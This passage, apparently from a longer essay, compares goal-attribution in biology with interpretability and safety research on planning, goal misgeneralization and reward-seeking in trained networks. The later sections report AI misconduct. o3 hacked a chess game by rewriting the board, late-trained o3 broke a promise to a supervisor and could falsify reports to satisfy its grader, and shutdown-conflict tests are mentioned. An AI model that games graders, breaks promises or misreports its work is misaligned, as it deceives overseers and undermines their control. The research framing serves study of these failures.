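Dennett had long defended a way of using goals in explanations that requires no special ingredient. He distinguished three stances towards a system such as a chess computer. From the *physical stance*, one would predict its next move by following the currents through its circuits, which is hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, one consults the program and assumes that the machine works as its makers intended. From the *intentional stance*, one assumes that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move. A good player can often predict its move this way without having seen any of the code.

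Dennett thought that if the intentional stance reliably lets us predict what a system will do, there is no further question about whether it *really* has beliefs and desires. But the predictions have to be useful. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is doesn't help us predict anything, because we already knew it would stay there.

Treating the piping plover as an agent is helpful because someone who knows what the bird seems to want can predict that it will move its broken-wing display when the predator changes direction. Treating the bacterium as an agent is less helpful, because it will chase a useless molecule that fits its receptors. A biologist who knew the receptors would expect this, but someone who assumed that the bacterium wanted food would not.

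In a 2020 essay with the biologist Michael Levin, Dennett urged biologists to catch up with engineers, who had been building machines with goals since the 1940s. Bourrat and Barron find parts of the essay surprising because those passages read as though cells literally had goals, whereas Dennett usually justified such talk by its usefulness. Their position is closer to Dennett's earlier view. A full account of how the heart works would fill a book, and often it is enough to say that the heart is for pumping blood. Talk of goals is a shorthand that can also suggest hypotheses, and they think a description of the mechanism could in principle replace it.

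Such shorthand can also mislead. Bourrat and Barron give the example of worker honeybees. Biologists once thought the workers' role was to serve the queen and raise her offspring. This description sounded natural, but it obscured the fact that the workers collectively control the queen.

### When the parts want different things

Okasha defends treating an organism as if it were maximising its fitness, but only if it has what he calls unity of purpose in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the subject of his interview on Big Biology's *Ep 115*. This means that the organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. A salmon's nose, muscles and fat reserves all help it breed, so it makes sense to ask what the fish should do next to leave the most young. If its traits served conflicting ends, no answer to that question would predict its behaviour.

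This condition usually holds well enough because genes can reach the next generation only through eggs or sperm, and a gene on one of a pair of chromosomes normally has an even chance of getting into each. When the odds are even, a gene can't improve its chances at the expense of the others, so it usually spreads by helping the whole organism reproduce.

A retrotransposon is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA. An enzyme then copies the RNA back into DNA, and this new DNA joins the genome at a different place. Some retrotransposons carry the instructions for the enzymes they need, while the rest depend on enzymes encoded by other retrotransposons.

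Suppose, with invented numbers, that each fish in a population leaves ten young. On average, five of them will inherit a harmless gene that the parent carries on one chromosome. Now suppose that a retrotransposon on one chromosome has also copied itself onto a chromosome of a different pair, in all the cells that form eggs or sperm. Each young fish has a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance of inheriting neither copy, so three quarters will on average inherit at least one. If the new copy damages something useful, so that the parent leaves only eight young, six of them will still inherit the element. This is more than the five that inherit the harmless gene, so the element becomes more common even though its carrier leaves a fifth fewer offspring.

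If we say that a fish is trying to leave as many young as possible, we will predict its swimming correctly but mispredict what a retrotransposon in its genome does. It would be more helpful to treat the retrotransposon as if it had its own goal, which conflicts with the fish's. Biologists often talk this way about "selfish" genes. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* points out that this is curious, because formal accounts of organisms usually avoid such language.

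Bourrat and Barron propose a test that leads to a similar result. The test is whether something could keep itself going and reproduce after being moved to a random place within its normal environment. A salmon could, at least for a time, but a heart could not, because it has to be connected to the right vessels. Most genes could not either, because they need to be at particular places on a chromosome, but a retrotransposon that supplies its own enzymes could copy itself from many places in the genome. It is therefore a candidate for having goals, although Bourrat and Barron do not say that it has any. The test works less well for a worker honeybee, which seldom reproduces and does not last long without its colony. The colony is a much better candidate than the bee, yet a bee flying back to its hive seems as goal-directed as a salmon.

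Biologists can check Okasha's condition by finding out whether an organism's parts contribute to the same end. Where they don't, biologists know not to rely on predictions about what the organism "wants". This gives describing organisms as agents more content than DiFrisco and Gawne allow. But when the description works, it is because selection has given the parts a common interest, so using it is a way of applying the theory of selection rather than adding to it.

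### Seeing goals that are not there

People may find the agency view attractive for reasons that have little to do with biology. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a box. Viewers described chases, bullying and rescues. DiFrisco and Gawne suggest that the same habit leads scientists to see agents in nature. They cite a 2020 study in which Roberts and colleagues asked people whether statements such as "the Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light" were true. Some participants accepted such statements when they had to answer within about three seconds but rejected them when they had time to think.

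Ball replies that the film's viewers were not really wrong. Heider and Simmel had planned the movements to look purposeful, so there were goals behind them, and the viewers only attributed those goals to the shapes instead of the filmmakers. That is true of the film, but people also seem to see purposes in the ozone layer, whose behaviour nobody planned.

DiFrisco and Gawne accept that people's habit of seeing agents everywhere does not prove the agency view false. The habit is sometimes right, as when the agent is a person. But a strong impression that a bacterium is *trying* to reach food is poor evidence that it is, because people would probably have that impression whether or not it was.

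### What a test would look like

The swimming bacterium could provide a fairer test than the argument has had so far. One group of modellers would use the cell's signalling pathway, including the pathway's links to metabolism, and what is known about the conditions in which the cell's ancestors lived. A second group would use only the cell's supposed goals and some measure of its agency, of the kind Potter wants to develop. Both would predict how the cell will behave in combinations of food, temperature and acidity that neither group has seen tested.

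If the second group did better, and the same measure also worked for very different organisms, DiFrisco and Gawne would have the testable predictions they say are missing. If the first group always did at least as well, and adding the measure of agency to its model didn't improve it, that would support their view that the concept explains nothing more. An even bigger problem for their view would be an organism without a nervous system that kept returning to some state by several different routes, although neither that state nor the mechanism behind it had ever helped its ancestors. The insects on car bonnets are not an example of this, because their mistake comes from a mechanism that selection favoured.

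Good predictions from goals alone would not prove Walsh's stronger claim that goals are irreducible. Dennett would also expect such predictions to succeed wherever the machinery is too complicated to follow in detail, as in the chess computer.

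## Plans and goals found in trained networks

Researchers can examine a trained network far more closely than a salmon or even a bacterium. They can record every number inside it, change a few of them and run the same situation again. This helps them separate three easily confused questions: whether a network plans, whether it has a goal, and whether that goal differs from its training objective. A network could plan well while pursuing exactly what its training rewarded, or pursue something else without planning at all.

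### Finding a plan in a puzzle network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Programs that play such games well often have a hand-written planner, which tries out sequences of moves on a model of the game. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that does well at Sokoban without such a planner. It learns only from reward, yet it solves more puzzles if researchers make it stand still for a few steps first, perhaps because it uses those steps to work out its moves.

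In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this type and looked for plans inside it. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

The network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from one square's numbers whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the player would next enter the square. Each probe had only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle, and the probes did much better than similar probes given only the board. The predicted moves usually joined into routes from boxes to targets.

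The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples. In one, it first planned a direct route for a box, then switched to a longer one because the direct route was blocked. The plans also became more accurate while the researchers kept the agent still for five steps, as one would expect if the network was searching.

To find out whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. A probe's weights for "down" form a list of 32 numbers. Adding that list to a square's own numbers,

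*g*′ = *g* + *w*,

pushes the network towards representing "down" at that square. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They then marked squares on the short route as "never" and supplied a direction for the first step of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random lists of about the same size.

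| Layer changed | Player's route: probe's list | Player's route: random list | Box's route: probe's list | Box's route: random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random lists varied greatly in their effect, and some disturbed the agent enough to send it the long way by accident. The advantage for boxes is therefore modest in the first layer, though it is very large in the third. The researchers supplied only the start of the new route, and in the examples they examined, the network's own plan then changed to include the rest.

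Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read plans from a copy, the more that copy benefited from extra time before its first move. This suggests that the plans are connected to the computation the network does in that extra time.

### How the network makes its plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the algorithm in a network of the same design. They found the plan in individual channels, so they did not need probes. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. In one channel, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right, and in another it means that the box will go down. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which store future moves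 of the boxes or the player. The other 37 mostly hold the very next move, the positions of objects, or something the researchers could not interpret.

A plan begins as short pieces of path next to the boxes and the targets. The network then applies small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. One kernel extends a "right" value to the next square on the right, while another extends it backwards. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. If each end grew one square per round, a path of eight squares would be complete after four rounds instead of eight. The kernels that let a path turn a corner are weaker, so paths tend to run straight where they can.

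Obstacles put negative values into the path channels. The same kernels spread these values back along the path, so a route that leads into a wall fades from its far end and another can replace it. When two good routes remain, the direction with the stronger value suppresses the other. In a level built so that a box could go down and then right or right and then down, only one route normally stayed active after two steps. When the connections between the "down" and "right" channels were removed, both did.

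To test whether the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what chosen channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute what it could from the board. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing more channels may explain part of this difference, but erasing random sets of 37 path channels still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

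They also changed the values in particular channels to make the agent take a different move. This worked 86.3 per cent of the time with the channels for boxes, compared with 82.5 per cent for probes, and 53.2 per cent with the channels for the player's own movement, compared with 20.7 per cent for probes. The movement channels worked less often partly because they affect the agent only when it is not pushing a box.

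In a further test, the researchers multiplied the weights in the network's path-extending kernels by 1.4. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but this change let it keep longer paths stable and solve a 40 × 40 level. The researchers found similar mechanisms in four more networks that had started from different random weights.

### Is it a mesa-optimiser?

People chose much of what made this possible: the reward, the puzzles, and a network that repeats its calculations before each move and has a memory laid out like the board. This design suits an algorithm that spreads paths from square to square. But nobody wrote the rules for extending or abandoning a path, or programmed the network to search from both ends. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network with a different design, and in one trained to play a small version of Pac-Man. They consider it an open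 question whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. A mesa-optimiser must have both a search and an inner objective that guides it. The search is hard to dispute now that researchers can follow it from square to square and redirect it. The inner objective is less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the values in the path channels to estimates of how good each move is, because targets add positive values, obstacles add negative ones, and the strongest path survives.

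They also point out that the values in the path channels do not fall as a route gets longer, even though the training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step. The network selects short routes only because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. No part of the plan seems to record a route's total penalty.

Someone who thinks a mesa-optimiser needs a separate objective that its search uses could therefore deny that the network is one. The network fits Okasha's looser idea of a goal much better than a bacterium does, because it has states that represent where the boxes will go and help to get them there. It seems fair to say that the network plans and, at least within Sokoban, has a goal. That goal is unsurprising, since training rewarded the network for pushing boxes onto targets.

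### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe the best-known case of a learned goal that differed from the training objective. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it usually ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

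An agent that ignores a coin will still run into it fairly often. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than because it was attracted to the coin.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one that had stopped working. They compare how probable the agent's route is under two assumptions. The first is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the second is that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. The calculation averages over the possible goals in the first case and the possible rules in the second. If the route is more probable under the first assumption and the agent still gets little reward, it counts as pursuing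 the wrong goal. On a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a route to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that followed a memorised route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation is impractical for anything as complicated as CoinRun.

The CoinRun agent's exact goal is also hard to identify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. But Langosco and colleagues also tested levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so "keep going right" describes its behaviour better. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, had learned a different substitute for the coin, giving its highest values to positions just before the wall.

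Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and a rule for moving right past obstacles could produce the same behaviour without planning.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes an agent trained in a maze with keys and chests. Only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were later twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. The reward had not changed, but the agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake rather than just as a means of opening chests.

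In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the mismatch. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But someone must first notice which two goals the training levels fail to separate.

A newer method is designed to automatically give more weight to training levels that separate the right goal from a substitute. If only one level in a thousand does this, an agent that fails only there loses a tenth of a per cent of its average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. Training for minimax regret instead aims to reduce the largest gap between the agent's reward and the best possible one, so failure on the rare level matters much more. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found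 that methods based on this idea produced agents with the wrong goal less often than ordinary training, but still did so sometimes.

### Goals that outlast their training

An agent might learn a wrong goal and then lose it when engineers train it on something else. Brown and Young tested this with agents that learned to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and another 96 then trained on a second. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had met in training.

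Training had not rewarded the agents for ranking these objects consistently, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. This is good evidence of stable preferences, though it does not show whether the agents plan.

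The first goal often had a lasting effect. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows how this can happen. Let an object's score be the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, with every value starting at zero. Training on a goal raises its score to 1 by adding half the shortfall to the value of its colour and half to the value of its shape. Suppose an agent trains first on red crosses and then on red rings.

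| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After further training on red rings | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The second stage does not reduce the value of crosses. It makes red more valuable, and rings gain only half as much value as they would have if red had started at zero. A red cross now scores 1.25 and a red ring 1, so the agent would choose the cross about 56 per cent of the time, although its latest training rewarded only rings. Brown and Young observed all three effects on colour and shape values in their trained agents.

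Their full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. When they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The study used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one random start for each agent.

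Brown and Young's agents usually generalised by shape more than by colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both experiments test a version of Hubinger and colleagues' question about red doors, and the answer appears to depend on details of the network, the objects or the training that nobody has yet identified.

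### A language model on a grid

These agents learned their goals from reward. A language model can also get a goal from its instructions, and researchers can test how consistently it pursues that goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach a marked square, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

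The model made more mistakes on larger and more complicated grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This resembles the plasticity that Nagel looked for and suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to accidental features of the map.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another set of grids with two equally short routes, the model reached the goal slightly less often if one route contained a useless key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually lead to progress in games. If so, a learned association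 was competing with the goal in the instructions.

A probe of the model's internal state identified the contents of a square correctly about 70 per cent of the time. It usually located the model's own position and the goal to within two squares, but was much worse at finding walls. A simpler linear probe did poorly, so the model's internal map is harder to read than the plans in the Sokoban network.

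About 58 per cent of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this blurred, decoded map. This supports the idea that many mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the agreement must be due to chance, however, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid.

Another probe tested for plans by predicting the model's moves from its internal state. Using the state just after reasoning, it predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time. The state before reasoning was better for predicting long sequences, but the probe got all of the first five moves right in only about 7 per cent of cases. Chance would give about 0.1 per cent, so the state contains some information about later moves, but much less than in the Sokoban network.

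The main gap is in the causal evidence. Bush and colleagues could steer their agent by changing its plan in a single layer. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the language model's state with parts from a grid where the goal or the agent had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the parts in every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. Their results fit a model that pursues its assigned goal using a rough inner map, but they do not yet show that the map guides its moves, and they do not address whether the model has goals of its own.

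### A warning from research on apes

Other researchers have made stronger claims about language models, including that some scheme, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers do not want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Observers took this as evidence that she could combine words to describe something new.

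The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, until he recorded their sessions and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim also produced long strings of signs that just repeated a request for food. The earlier researchers had remembered the impressive combinations but had no estimate of how often these would occur by chance.

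Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming. One group of researchers reported that models often hacked a chess game to avoid losing. This was justified for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacking, and those might just have been bad moves. In other studies, researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then give it a conflicting instruction to shut down. If the model hesitates, this sounds sinister. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better.

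They also object to saying that models "pretend" or "understand that they are scheming", because one model can play many roles, just as an actor can play a gangster without wanting to commit crimes.

One researcher whose work they criticised agreed with much of this, but defended some of the practices. He argued that controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, but matter less for refuting a claim that it *never* does, since one clear failure is enough. He also thought that the comparison with actors supported using mental language. If a model usually plays the same helpful assistant, what that character seems to want is important for predicting what users will encounter.

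That seems right for prediction, and it is close to Dennett's reason for attributing goals to a chess computer. But it makes the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for more important. Before attributing a goal to the usual character, researchers need evidence that the goal appears outside the story they wrote.

### Models that follow the grader

A more recent study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), has much better controls. It tests whether training can make a model follow its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, even when its developers or users would prefer something else. The two aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader's rewards and the developers' wishes.

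Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another; in the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy tends to adopt the style that the grader prefers in its documents, the information about the grader must be influencing its choice. This resembles Dickinson's test of whether a rat's action depends on the action's outcome.

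Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the developers or users. It usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of the four tests.

They then applied it to four versions of o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more. The model's behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and developers. The researchers conclude that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general.

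They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the developers valued honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
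| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. However, both early copies broke the promise much less often than the early version had before reading the documents, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The documents also described situations like the one in the test. These problems make the exact percentages less informative, but they do not easily explain why the gap between the two copies grew so much.

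Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from inside a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When researchers weakened the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This intervention is closer to the Sokoban ones than anything Arghal and colleagues could do.

The faults of o3 and the CoinRun agent are nearly opposite. The CoinRun agent was trained on the objective its designers wanted, but it learned something else. The late version of o3 seems to have moved closer to its training objective, the grader's score, and further from what the grader's designers wanted. Training need not make a system pursue reward, as Turner points out, but here it seems to have done so to some extent. The method cannot determine whether o3 pursues the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else.

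### An old direction with a new effect

Further training can also change what an existing part of a network does. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the language model Llama-3.1-8B with a version tuned to reason through problems step by step. The tuned version often backtracks, writing "Wait" or "Hmm" and trying another approach.

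Ward and colleagues collected examples of these changes of course and looked at the text roughly 8 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) before each one. They ran the same text through the base (original) model and recorded the numbers its tenth layer produced. They then subtracted the average elsewhere from the average at these points to get a direction, a list of numbers they could add to either model's state as it wrote.

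Adding the direction made the tuned model backtrack far more often, but it had no such effect in the base model, even though the direction came from the base model. A direction calculated from the tuned model was similar to the first, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean they pointed the same way), and it did not make the base model backtrack either. So the tuning seems to have changed what happens after the direction appears more than it changed the direction itself.

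Random noise also made the tuned model write "Wait" somewhat more often, but the direction had a much larger effect than either noise or directions taken from other kinds of reasoning. The direction did not simply make the word "wait" more likely as the next output, which suggests that it represents something earlier in the process. In a later, informal account, Ward, Lin and colleagues said they were not sure what it represented. They had wondered whether it was uncertainty, but their tests were inconclusive.

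"Exaptation" fits the order of events well. The base model had the direction before anyone tuned it to reason, so the direction cannot have arisen because it causes backtracking in the tuned version. The *rnk* promoter likewise existed in Lenski's bacteria before it switched on a citrate transporter. It is harder to establish what the direction did originally. It may have helped the base model predict text, which would make it equivalent to an adaptation that took on a new use. Or it may have been a by-product of something else the model learned, like the hollow in a snail's shell.

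It is also possible that the direction had a similar use before tuning. People change their minds in writing, and the base model had learned to predict much of what people write. If the direction already helped it predict such passages, tuning gave an existing role a stronger effect, much as the citrate transporter kept carrying citrate under new conditions.

The tuned model may not normally rely on the direction, either. Ward and colleagues found the direction in many places where the model did not backtrack, and found some backtracking where the direction was absent. They think it is one of several signals involved. An exaptation must also be useful in its new role, and a direction that makes a model write "Wait" may not help it reason. Researchers could test this by removing the direction from the tuned model and checking whether the model solves fewer problems. Removing it from the base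 model and seeing which predictions get worse might show what it originally did there.
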